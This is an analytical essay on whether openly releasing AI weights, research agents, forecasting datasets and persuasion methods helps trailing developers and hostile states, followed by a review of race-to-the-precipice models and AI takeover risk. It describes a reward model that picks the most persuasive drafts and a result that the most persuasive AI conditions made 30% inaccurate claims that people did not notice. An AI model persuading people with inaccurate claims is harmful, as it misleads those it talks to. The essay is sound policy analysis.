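Downloaded weights are most useful to a state with good engineers and few chips. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research using a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. *s1* also used 16 chips to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, whereas DeepSeek needed 512 for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning alone. Export controls can make thousands of advanced chips hard to obtain, but 16 are much easier to get through a middleman.

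Such a state could also benefit greatly from a small group's paper or dataset, because its engineers could apply either to a model they had already downloaded. A paper on more efficient pre-training would help them much less until they had more chips.

A state without engineers or chips needs somebody else to turn the weights into a working product. In September and October 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The committee's account doesn't establish whether a government was responsible or how skilled the attacker was. But the attacker apparently didn't have to build the tool or the model, and a poorly equipped state would need the same kind of help. Published scaffolding could be more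 useful to such a state than a paper, if it was easy to install.

Paid access would often serve this state just as well, unless it expected to lose its account or wanted to use the model for something the provider would block.

### After the best open models became Chinese

ChatBIT's developers started from an American model, but most of the models named in the later notices are Chinese. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) says Chinese open-weight models have become "unavoidable" in global competition. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, have in turn built products on Chinese models.

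This considerably weakens the argument that Western publication is what arms rival states, at least for weights. If an American developer releases a model that is no better than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 at anything a military needs, the PLA gains almost nothing. Other states also gain little, because they can download the Chinese models. A release helps these states only if it is better, cheaper to run or easier to adapt than the models already available.

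The argument remains stronger for papers and data, which can help Chinese companies build the models that the PLA later adopts. A Chinese company's model can also contain Western contributions. The 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model that the PLA laboratory wanted was probably the distilled version of R1 that DeepSeek made from Meta's Llama. If so, the laboratory was still asking for American weights in 2025, although DeepSeek had trained them further.

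Older releases may also have mattered more to militaries than to leading developers. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had built intelligence tools on foreign and Chinese models, including models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience. BigScience's model, BLOOM, seems to have been little help to the leading labs.

Military researchers can use Western models even when the developers publish nothing. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

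American policy towards open models is also divided. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned that Chinese open models could become the world standard if the United States fell behind. The congressional committees now want to build an American alternative to China's open-weight models. The PLA could download that model too. It would gain little from a model that only matched Chinese ones, but one good enough to win customers from them might also be better for some military tasks.

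Western weights could become more valuable again if China restricted access to its own. The House committee says Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. The PLA would presumably keep its access, so a new Western model of similar quality would still add little to what it had. But a state without strong developers of its own would be left with the older Chinese models it had already downloaded, and the same Western release could save it months.

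## Forecasting, research and persuasion tools released openly

Small groups that build epistemic AI release software for research agents, sets of forecasting questions, small trained models and experiments on what changes people's minds. They rarely have a frontier model's weights to publish. How much these releases help trailing developers depends largely on whether the releases give a model a skill it lacked or only make better use of skills it already has.

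### Research agents

On 2 February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web, reads what it finds, changes its plan as it learns more and writes a report. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it does in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the underlying model as an early version of o3 optimised for web browsing, which can also read users' files and write and run its own code. OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access to the agent, at first only to Pro subscribers.

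OpenAI's deep research agent correctly answered 26% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge (McKenna, *OpenAI’s deep research can complete 26% of Humanity’s Last Exam*, 2025). *Agents Go Deep* reports that R1 and o1 had scored about 9%, but neither could use the web during the test. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from OpenAI's training and how much from web access.

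About a day after OpenAI launched Deep Research, Hugging Face released an open version. On GAIA, a test of 450 questions that are hard to answer without tools, the open version scored 55.15%, compared with 67.36% for OpenAI's agent, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica*. Hugging Face put its code on GitHub, and The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* lists several other open versions.

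Hugging Face rebuilt the scaffolding around a model but not the training, so press reports that called its agent a replica overstated what it had done. The agent scored 12 points below OpenAI's and 8 points below the previous record of 63.64%. Hugging Face could measure its progress within a day because the GAIA benchmark already existed, so in this case a shared benchmark helped a follower as much as the leader.

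An open scaffold called gpt-researcher offered agentic web search in 2023, long before Google introduced its own Deep Research in December 2024. The builders of gpt-researcher couldn't have said that the frontier labs already sold such a tool, though the models of 2023 were too weak for followers to gain much from it. By February 2025, several groups were publishing research agents, so a small group that published another would probably have saved followers only days.

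Followers gained more when developers began releasing trained agents, because anyone who downloads one gets the training that Hugging Face had skipped. Alibaba later published Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-source model for long research tasks. McConnon reports in *Deep research on a dime* that it rose to the top of Hugging Face's list of most downloaded models. Alibaba claimed that it was faster and cheaper than other agents capable of complex research. By the end of September 2025, other developers had trained search agents with as few as 4 billion weights.

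Meanwhile, OpenAI kept improving its deep research agent. It added a visual browser in July 2025, and in February 2026 it let users connect the agent to other apps and restrict its searches to sites they trust. An open agent that matches the February 2025 version is therefore still behind the current product.

Scaffolding for a research agent helps trailing developers with one kind of task, and it loses value as models become able to plan a search with less guidance. A trained agent is more broadly useful, because training a model to search, judge what it has found and try another approach should also help it with other long tasks. These include tasks its developer never intended, such as collecting information about an organisation's staff and computer systems before an attack.

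### Training a small model to forecast

Claims about AI forecasting have a poor record. In 2024, several teams reported systems that were nearly as good as superforecasters, people who consistently predict events better than almost everyone else. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the flaws that discredited these claims. Some teams tested too few questions. Some asked about events that happened before the model's training data ended, so the model could remember the answer. In other cases, searches meant to supply background news returned articles written after the event.

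More careful tests show steady improvement. The usual measure is the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In a test that began in summer 2024, GPT-4o scored 0.133, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.122, the median public forecast 0.121, and superforecasters 0.096.

In the same test, models that scored higher on measures of general ability, or were trained with more compute, forecast better. This supports the view that a forecasting release adds little, because if the skill mostly comes with general ability, trailing developers will gain it as they catch up, whatever a small group publishes.

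The OpenForecaster project is evidence against that view. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a small model specifically to forecast and released the model, the code and the data in December 2025. They wanted far more questions than prediction markets could supply. Most market questions also have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can be right half the time by luck, and training then rewards bad reasoning. Chandak and colleagues therefore had other models write open-ended questions from old news:

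1. DeepSeek-V3 wrote three questions for each of about 248,000 articles from June 2023 to April 2025, with short answers taken from the article.
2. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rejected 60% of them, mostly because the article didn't clearly settle the answer, and kept the best remaining question from each article.
3. It rewrote questions that gave the answer away. Over 40% of those selected had contained it word for word.
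4. The team removed numerical answers and events from before 2024, which left 52,183 questions.

They then trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method DeepSeek had used for R1. For each question, the model gives an answer and the probability *q* that it is right. The reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *q*². This is highest when *q* = *p*, so the model does best when the probability it gives is accurate.

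The reward barely encourages guessing on hard questions. When *q* is honest, the expected reward is *p*², so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns zero. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for every right answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.0525. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

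Its developers tested OpenForecaster8B on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, drawn from five news outlets not used in training. The model received extracts from news published at least a month before each event. On a version of the Brier score adapted to open-ended answers, it beat OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has 15 times as many weights. It gave more correct answers than a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, but slightly fewer than the other large models. On 86 questions from another test, FutureX, it gave the most correct answers of any model compared. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it improved with training but stayed behind a few larger models.

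Chandak and colleagues say that their model became competitive with "proprietary" models such as GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-Mini. The first two are open-weight, so only Grok-3-Mini, a small version of xAI's model, is closed. The results are good evidence that specialized training can make up for size among open models, but much weaker evidence that a small open model can equal the best closed ones.

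The test also left out models whose training data reached past May 2025, because they might have known the outcomes. Closed models have improved a great deal since then. A fair comparison with the leading models of 2026 needs questions about events after all of them were trained, and the same news extracts for every model.

It is uncertain how much time the release saved followers, because the main idea was already public. In an essay published by Forethought in August 2024, Finnveden had recommended generating forecasting questions automatically, and Lee and colleagues proposed large-scale training on news and other web data five months before OpenForecaster appeared. The base model, the training algorithm, the models that wrote and checked the questions, and the news archive were also free to download. A well-staffed company could probably have built something similar within months.

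Without the results that Chandak and colleagues published, a follower would still have made expensive mistakes. When they trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to spot answers hidden in the questions. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the hidden answers removed.

The recipe will probably help followers for longer than the questions will. A question teaches or tests forecasting only if the model doesn't already know the answer, so Chandak and colleagues warn that any fixed set loses value as people adopt newer models. Researchers can still salvage part of an old set. *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting* (2026) reused two older open datasets, re-extracting the answers in OpenEP and splitting OpenForecast at its own model's knowledge cutoff.

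Some evidence suggests that forecast training teaches a general skill. After training, OpenForecaster8B's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely on tests of factual knowledge and science. A model with well-calibrated confidence can flag when it is probably wrong instead of inventing an answer. But training only on open-ended questions didn't improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. If the skill doesn't carry over between two kinds of forecasting, the same training seems unlikely to have made the model much better at planning.

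The method can be applied more widely than the model itself, because it rewards correct predictions of recorded outcomes and trailing developers can supply their own records. An aid organisation could train a model on records of past famines, and a criminal group could train one on records of which fraudulent messages led to payments.

### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December 2025, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far. Almost 77,000 participants in Britain each talked with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference in points from a control group that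 had no such conversation.

The researchers tested two kinds of post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. In the first, they fine-tuned a model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which had no significant effect on its persuasiveness. In the second, they trained a separate reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and used the one the reward model scored highest.

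Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In this experiment, using a reward model to choose among draft replies helped open models more than closed ones. It added an average of 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 for the two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion weights. For closed models it added only 0.6 to an effect of 9.8, possibly because their developers' own training had made the draft replies more alike.

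| Model | Persuasive effect in points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | About 6 |
| The same model with the reward model | About 9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 |

The small open model caught up with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o but was almost 3 points behind the March 2025 version. The figures come from different rounds of the study, so small differences in the table mean little.

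Kobi Hackenburg described the result more boldly in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), saying that very small models can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as "massive, proprietary AI systems". But the team picked the small model's replies with a reward model, which it had made by fine-tuning GPT-4o, a closed model, through OpenAI's service. A trailing developer without access to GPT-4o would need to train an open reward model, and the experiments don't show how well that would work. The developer would also need conversations for the training. The team published its code and summary data but withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy.

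Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Followers could easily use this finding too, because the instruction is a few lines of text that anyone can copy from the paper. It may not work with every model, since other researchers have found that such prompts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so.

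Hackenburg and several of the same colleagues used this strategy in their next project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with people who had a strong incentive to win. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. In a separate test, people who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who talked with professional fundraisers.

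These 2026 experiments suggest that much of AI's advantage over experts doesn't require a frontier model. When the researchers limited AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist, it did no better than coached debaters. The limit cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Any open model can write quickly and at length, although a weaker one may choose poorer arguments. All the persuading models in the experiments were closed, so the results don't show whether open ones can also beat experts.

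The effects also faded. When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating after about four and a half months. Outside a paid study, few people would spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a chatbot about policy. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* noted in December 2025 that there was little evidence of large-scale malicious use of such systems. By 2026, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, covert influence operations were reportedly holding two-way text conversations with the public.

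More worryingly, the reward model made the open models slightly less accurate as well as more persuasive. In the conditions that made AI most persuasive, 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. People didn't notice, since in the 2026 experiments the share of inaccurate claims a persuader made had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

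The finding that facts persuade could help a public-health service as much as a propagandist, but it is useful only for persuasion. The reward model is more flexible. A group could train one to predict how well people answer questions about a topic after a conversation, instead of how far they change their minds, and use it to pick the clearest explanation. The method also transfers in the other direction, so a paper on choosing clear explanations could help someone build a more effective propaganda tool.

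### The case for wide access

Finnveden gives a political reason for letting these abilities spread. If AI becomes very good at analysing evidence and predicting events, several key actors, such as AI companies, governments and opposition parties, may need it at about the same time to check one another.

Suppose a government says its AI forecasts that a new surveillance law will prevent several attacks a year. The opposition needs a comparable system to tell whether the forecast is honest or whether officials tried different wordings until they got the answer they wanted. It could then ask the same question with other assumptions and publish how the answers differ. Finnveden also suggests that groups with different politics could each train a truth-seeking AI and see whether their conclusions converge. They would need methods and data to do this, because accounts with one company's product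 would give them all the same AI.

Timing also matters, because people may be more willing to commit to a new way of settling disputes before they know which side it will favour. Forethought has warned more recently that whoever has the best epistemic tools could turn better information into money or political power, then use these to stay ahead.

The persuasion research adds a reason to prefer open weights to a service that everyone can buy. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access for users still leaves power with the supplier, who decides which positions a model will argue for. They add that cheap, widely available persuasion could help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer rivals, though any such benefit depends on how it compares with the persuasion it replaces.

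Finnveden thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from powerful people underestimating that risk, and Finnveden's probability of a takeover would more than halve if people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. If that is even roughly right, slowing the spread of good forecasting tools does a lot of harm, and a developer who counts only the harm from speeding up trailing developers will be too cautious about releasing them.

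These are good arguments, but they apply better to forecasting than to persuasion. A rival can check a forecast by making another one, and the outcome eventually shows which was better. Persuasion tools target voters, who usually have no AI of their own to examine the claims. If two parties have equally persuasive chatbots that talk to different people in private, the chatbots don't correct each other's errors, and the public may just hear twice as many false claims.

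Open release also reaches far more people than the actors Finnveden names. One of the OpenForecaster project's sample questions is who will become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. A journalist or an aid agency might well want that forecast, and so would the intelligence service of a country at war with Ukraine. A military could ask such a model how a neighbour would respond to each of several provocations and choose the one expected to draw the mildest response, without the model having to plan anything itself.

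AI companies, governments and parliamentary parties are few and easy to identify, so a developer could give all of them access without releasing the tools publicly. But someone has to decide who qualifies, and a government that controlled the list could leave out the opposition. In an authoritarian country, the people who most need an independent check may have no official standing, so a public download may be their only dependable form of access.

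The case for wide release seems convincing for research and forecasting tools that are no better than what hostile states and companies can already get. It is weak for a model or reward model trained specifically to change people's minds, because attackers gain from it directly, while having it too would not protect most of the people they target.

### Four ways to release a forecasting dataset

A small group might have 50,000 forecasting questions, their outcomes, the news available when each could have been asked, and a forecaster trained on this data. How much time the group could save a trailing developer depends on how hard the data would be to replace.

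The table compares two versions of the dataset, and all its times are invented. The ordinary version resembles OpenForecaster's, and a follower could make its own in six weeks with the published recipe. The unusual version contains analysts' recorded reasoning about wars and political crises and would take the follower nine months to match.

| Release | Usefulness | Scrutiny | Time saved, ordinary data | Time saved, unusual data |
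|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Anyone can run, retrain or adapt the forecaster | Outsiders can examine every part | 5 weeks | 8 months |
| Results and evaluation only | People can compare forecasters but don't get a new one | Outsiders can check the claimed accuracy | 1 week | 1 month |
| Hosted access | Anyone can ask for forecasts | Outsiders can test answers but not see how the group produced them | 1 week | 2 months |
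| Vetted users | A few users get nearly everything | Depends on whom the group admits | None, unless a copy leaks | None, unless a copy leaks |

Publishing everything is easiest to justify for the ordinary dataset. It saves a follower at most five weeks, or less if another group is about to publish something similar, and it lets researchers find errors that the builders missed, such as news reports published long after an event that make it easy to "predict". For the unusual dataset, publishing everything saves a follower eight months and may give it a skill it could not buy elsewhere.

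Publishing only results and evaluations suits forecasting better than most fields, because a forecasting group can publish its questions before anyone knows the answers. With an ordinary benchmark, developers can train on the answers once they are public. Forecasting questions also become usable as training data after the events happen, but a test needs few of them. OpenForecaster's main test had 302 questions, less than 1% as many as its training set.

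This option also provides most of the scrutiny that forecasting claims have needed. The exaggerated claims of 2024 came from small samples, events the models already knew about, and search results from after the event. An outsider can find all of these mistakes from the test questions, their dates and the articles the model received, without seeing the training data. Forethought recommends that organisations with good incentives but little money focus on publicly evaluating epistemic tools, which could cost less than building them and would push larger companies to improve theirs.

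The group still has to decide how much explanation to publish with its results. A score shows only that the method works. A sentence explaining that the model needs an extra point for each right answer could save a follower weeks of failed training runs. In one real case, the persuasion researchers published their code and summary data but not the conversations. Followers learned which methods worked, but they would have to collect tens of thousands of conversations to train the same reward model.

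Hosted access is the most useful option for people who want a forecast but don't want to train a model. The group can limit what people ask about and withdraw the service, but a follower could collect a few thousand forecasts to train on without attracting much attention. Those forecasts would be of little use to a company whose own model already forecasts better.

A hosted service would also be a poor fit for some of the people in Finnveden's argument, because their questions would reveal to the host what they are considering. An opposition party that wants to ask whether the prime minister would survive a leadership challenge in March, for example, may prefer to run a weaker model on its own computer.

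Sharing with vetted users helps followers least, as long as nobody passes on a copy. DeepMind did something similar when it gave AlphaFold 3's weights to academics who applied for them. A small group can check a few dozen applicants but is unlikely to find out what they do with the data afterwards. It can choose users more fairly by publishing its criteria and admitting researchers from rival political camps.

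The group can also release more later, but it can't take back a dataset that people have downloaded. It can start with public evaluation and a few vetted users, then publish the rest once comparable data are available elsewhere. However, forecasting questions go out of date during the wait as newer models learn the answers. After two years the questions might do little harm or good, though the analysts' reasoning could still be valuable to followers and everyone else.

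Full publication is probably right for the ordinary dataset. Public evaluation combined with vetted access would suit the unusual one better, because it would let outsiders test the group's claims and some of the most important users benefit without giving every trailing developer the results of eight months of work.

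## What faster catching up does to a race

A release that helps a follower can also shrink the lead of the developers ahead of it. A leader that expects a rival to overtake it within weeks may test its next model less thoroughly, or deploy it before finishing the safeguards. Faster catching up can therefore make the leader's own systems more dangerous, even if the follower never misuses anything.

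### Bostrom's argument about openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them should end up close to the frontier. At the time, the leading AI companies regularly published their research and sometimes their code.

A close race makes it hard for the leader to pause. Suppose a necessary safety mechanism takes six months to build, and the developer can't start on it until the rest of the system works. With a year's lead, the developer can finish it and still be first, but with a three-month lead it would fall behind, perhaps overtaken by a rival that skips the work. The more rivals are near the frontier, the more likely at least one of them would skip it.

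A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system less capable. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead might accept that handicap for a while and use the time to find a better method or reach an agreement with other developers.

Bostrom weighs these drawbacks against several benefits, including less concentrated power. If many developers have advanced AI, a single company or small group is less likely to keep the benefits to itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. But when everyone has the same algorithms, chips matter more, which favours governments and companies that are already rich. If advanced AI is only one clever idea away, openness instead favours small groups, because any of them might add that idea to what everyone else has published.

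Spreading power is also risky, because some future technology may make attack much easier than defence, and the chance that somebody uses it grows with the number of independent actors who have it. Bostrom tentatively concluded that, for someone trying to minimise the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, the political effects of openness were also negative on balance.

The other benefits are easier to accept. Wider use of existing AI would probably do more good than harm in the near term. Outsiders can also help with safety, where developers' optimism is especially likely to go uncorrected because they soon find out if a system performs badly but may not find out that it is unsafe. Developers also have less reason to hurry if they expect to share in the benefits whoever wins.

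The harm from publishing a method depends largely on timing. If the method would have spread anyway before AI became dangerous, publishing it early does little harm. A developer could therefore publish its methods now and keep them secret later, but others would then have no reason to believe its promise to share.

### A model with two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the concern about close races into a mathematical model. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first advanced AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

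A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can do one of two things:

- It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it on average.
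- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, but its AI works only with about that probability, so this is worth almost *s* − Δ.

The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, and safety can't exceed 1. It therefore chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

Armstrong and his co-authors give this formula for the case in which capabilities are public. They suggest that real teams could reach this point gradually, each lowering its safety a little in response to the other. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster, 1 − *s*.

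| Leader's lead Δ | Hostility *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If the laggard is fully hostile, halving the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the chance of disaster from 0.4 to 0.7. Such a laggard would give up every precaution to win, so the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows without falling behind. A mildly hostile laggard would rather let the leader win safely than take risks to win itself, so the leader can take full precautions even with a lead of 0.3.

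The lead in this model can be converted into months. If full precautions would delay a team by ten months, and each month of delay adds the same amount of safety, then a lead of 0.6 is six months. A paper that saves the trailing team three months and the leader none would halve that lead.

The formula also helps weigh Bostrom's point about sharing. Suppose openness halves the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 but also halves hostility from 1 to 0.5, because each side expects to benefit from the other's success. The chance of disaster stays at 0.4. Openness makes the leader less careful only if it shrinks the lead by a larger proportion than it shrinks hostility.

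A leading company might achieve this by making a binding promise to share. A small group probably can't achieve it by publishing a forecasting dataset, because the dataset gives OpenAI and Moonshot no new reason to trust each other.

### The assumptions behind the result

In the model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Precautions always slow a team down, and no team can wait, negotiate or share. Each of these assumptions is doubtful, and later models relax several of them.

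When there are more than two teams and their capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second-best team. If three fully hostile teams have capabilities of 1, 0.95 and 0.4, the leader is only 0.05 ahead, so the chance of disaster is 0.95. A release that lifts the third team to 0.7 doesn't change this, because the second team is still the leader's closest rival.

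Suppose the first two teams merge, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend to reduce the danger. If the merged team still has a capability of 1, its lead over the outsider is 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 0.4. The release that lifts the outsider's capability to 0.7 would then raise the chance of disaster to 0.7. Helping a distant follower may therefore do no harm while the leaders compete closely, but a lot of harm once they cooperate.

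A release can also turn bystanders into serious competitors. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and all are fully hostile, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The risk is higher with five because the top two tend to be closer in capability than two teams alone would be.

### What teams know about each other

Developers also learn from benchmarks and published results how far ahead or behind they are. In the original model, this knowledge raises the risk of disaster. For two fully hostile teams with capabilities between 0 and 2, the average chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. When capabilities are public, two closely matched teams know that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

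Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that this result depends on how decisive a small advantage is. Their paper is one of three preliminary drafts from 2022 on the website of GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. They let luck affect the outcome, so a team whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

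where *m* measures decisiveness. With an advantage of 0.1, a team wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5 and 88% of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the better team always wins and the leader's safety again becomes min(1, Δ/*e*).

In one simulation, public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only when *m* was above about 6. In less decisive races, where *m* is lower, teams that learn they are far apart take fewer risks, and this outweighs the added danger from teams that learn they are close. Helping a follower is therefore most dangerous when the help visibly closes the gap and small advantages decide the race. If luck matters more, teams gain less by cutting corners, so the same help is less harmful.

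Secret help could even reduce the risk. In the original model, two teams that know only their own capabilities each choose a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, so a more capable team is more careful. A follower that unexpectedly gained capability would take more precautions, and a leader that hadn't noticed would have no reason to take fewer. Even when the help comes from a published paper, others often can't see how much a particular follower has gained from it.

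Emery and colleagues also considered what happens if the loser's AI can cause a disaster. The race generally becomes more dangerous as more of the risk comes from the loser, partly because laggards tend to cut more corners. Each team also has a reason to leave safety to the other. This version is more realistic for open-weight models, since a second-best model can still help someone break into a hospital's network.

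### When an equal is safer than a laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to deploy a powerful technology. Each state's knowledge of the technology grows from level 1 to level 3 at a rate that depends on chance, and at level 3 the state can use it without any risk of disaster. Before then, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state at level 2 can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better, with less risk than a state at level 1 would face deploying the same version.

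A laggard state at level 1 can therefore compete only by using a system it barely understands. Once it has caught up at level 2, it can deploy an equally powerful one more safely.

Whether the laggard deploys its crude version depends on hostility (*e*) multiplied by the chance that this version will end the race. Suppose the safer option carries a 1% risk of disaster and a level-1 version ends the race 10% of the time. Under the paper's main conditions, no state takes any risk if *e* is 0.2 or less. Somewhat above that, the laggard still holds back but two equally advanced states would both deploy, so catching up raises the risk. If both hostility and the chance of success are high enough, the laggard deploys, and catching up lowers the risk.

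One release might therefore be harmful and the next one helpful. The first could take a hostile state from hopelessly behind to close enough to gamble. The second could bring it level, so that it can be patient. An outside group would struggle to predict which effect its release would have, especially on a military programme that publishes little.

Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their result as a general argument for helping laggards. They think reducing hostility may be more effective, and in their model it never increases the risk. They also expect that, in a world without secrets, laggards that had been too weak to matter would become capable enough to take dangerous risks.

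Their model also gives a reason to doubt the value of sharing safety research, which Bostrom thought "seems unambiguously good". In one example with fairly low hostility, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per deployment is below about 17%. Above about 20%, they wait longer and choose weaker versions. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore lead them to deploy the most powerful version and leave the total risk higher than before. If the risk per deployment is already low enough that both would deploy that version anyway, further improvements reduce the total risk.

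### Sharing in exchange for restraint

A leader can also use its discoveries to keep a laggard out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states that invest in AI research and may eventually reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives one of them a lasting advantage. Each state's research can cause accidents that harm both.

Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, the leader is sure of reaching the breakthrough first, and only one state runs risky experiments.

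Whether both sides accept the deal can depend on how far behind the laggard is. In one numerical example, a laggard that is one discovery behind refuses because it has a good chance of winning. If it is two behind, both sides accept. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because the laggard is too small a threat to justify a deal. A release that moved the laggard from three discoveries behind to two would therefore make the deal possible, while one that moved it from two to one would prevent it. When everyday AI advances are worth less, a distant laggard may give up, and helping it could bring it back into the race.

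The deal works only if the leader can stop sharing. If someone else publishes the same discoveries, the laggard gets them without agreeing to anything, and the leader has less to offer. From this point of view, a public release is worse than a private transfer of the same material from leader to laggard.

Stafford and Trager compare their deal to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty is probably one reason, along with others such as security guarantees from allies. But the evidence on technology sharing is mixed. Some studies have found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also found that joining the treaty made a state less likely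 to start a weapons programme.

AI research is probably harder to inspect than a nuclear site. According to the paper, the deal can still work when the leader can't see whether the laggard is cheating, but only in some cases, such as when the breakthrough is a long way off or accidents are very damaging. So far, no pair of AI developers is known to have made such a deal.

### Why followers publish

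These models take the help a follower receives as given, but followers also choose what to publish. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models that choice. In its model, a developer that opens its work gains from outsiders' improvements and a better reputation, while its rivals gain from what it reveals. Each developer cares only about its distance from its best rival.

Suppose a leader is at 100 and two followers are at 60 and 55 (these numbers are invented). If the follower at 60 publishes, it gains 4 points, the leader gains 1, and the other follower gains 6. The publisher's gap to the leader shrinks from 40 points to 37, so it is better off, and the other follower's larger gain doesn't matter to it. If the leader publishes, it might gain 4 points while the follower at 60 gains 15. Its lead would fall from 40 points to 29, so it keeps its work private.

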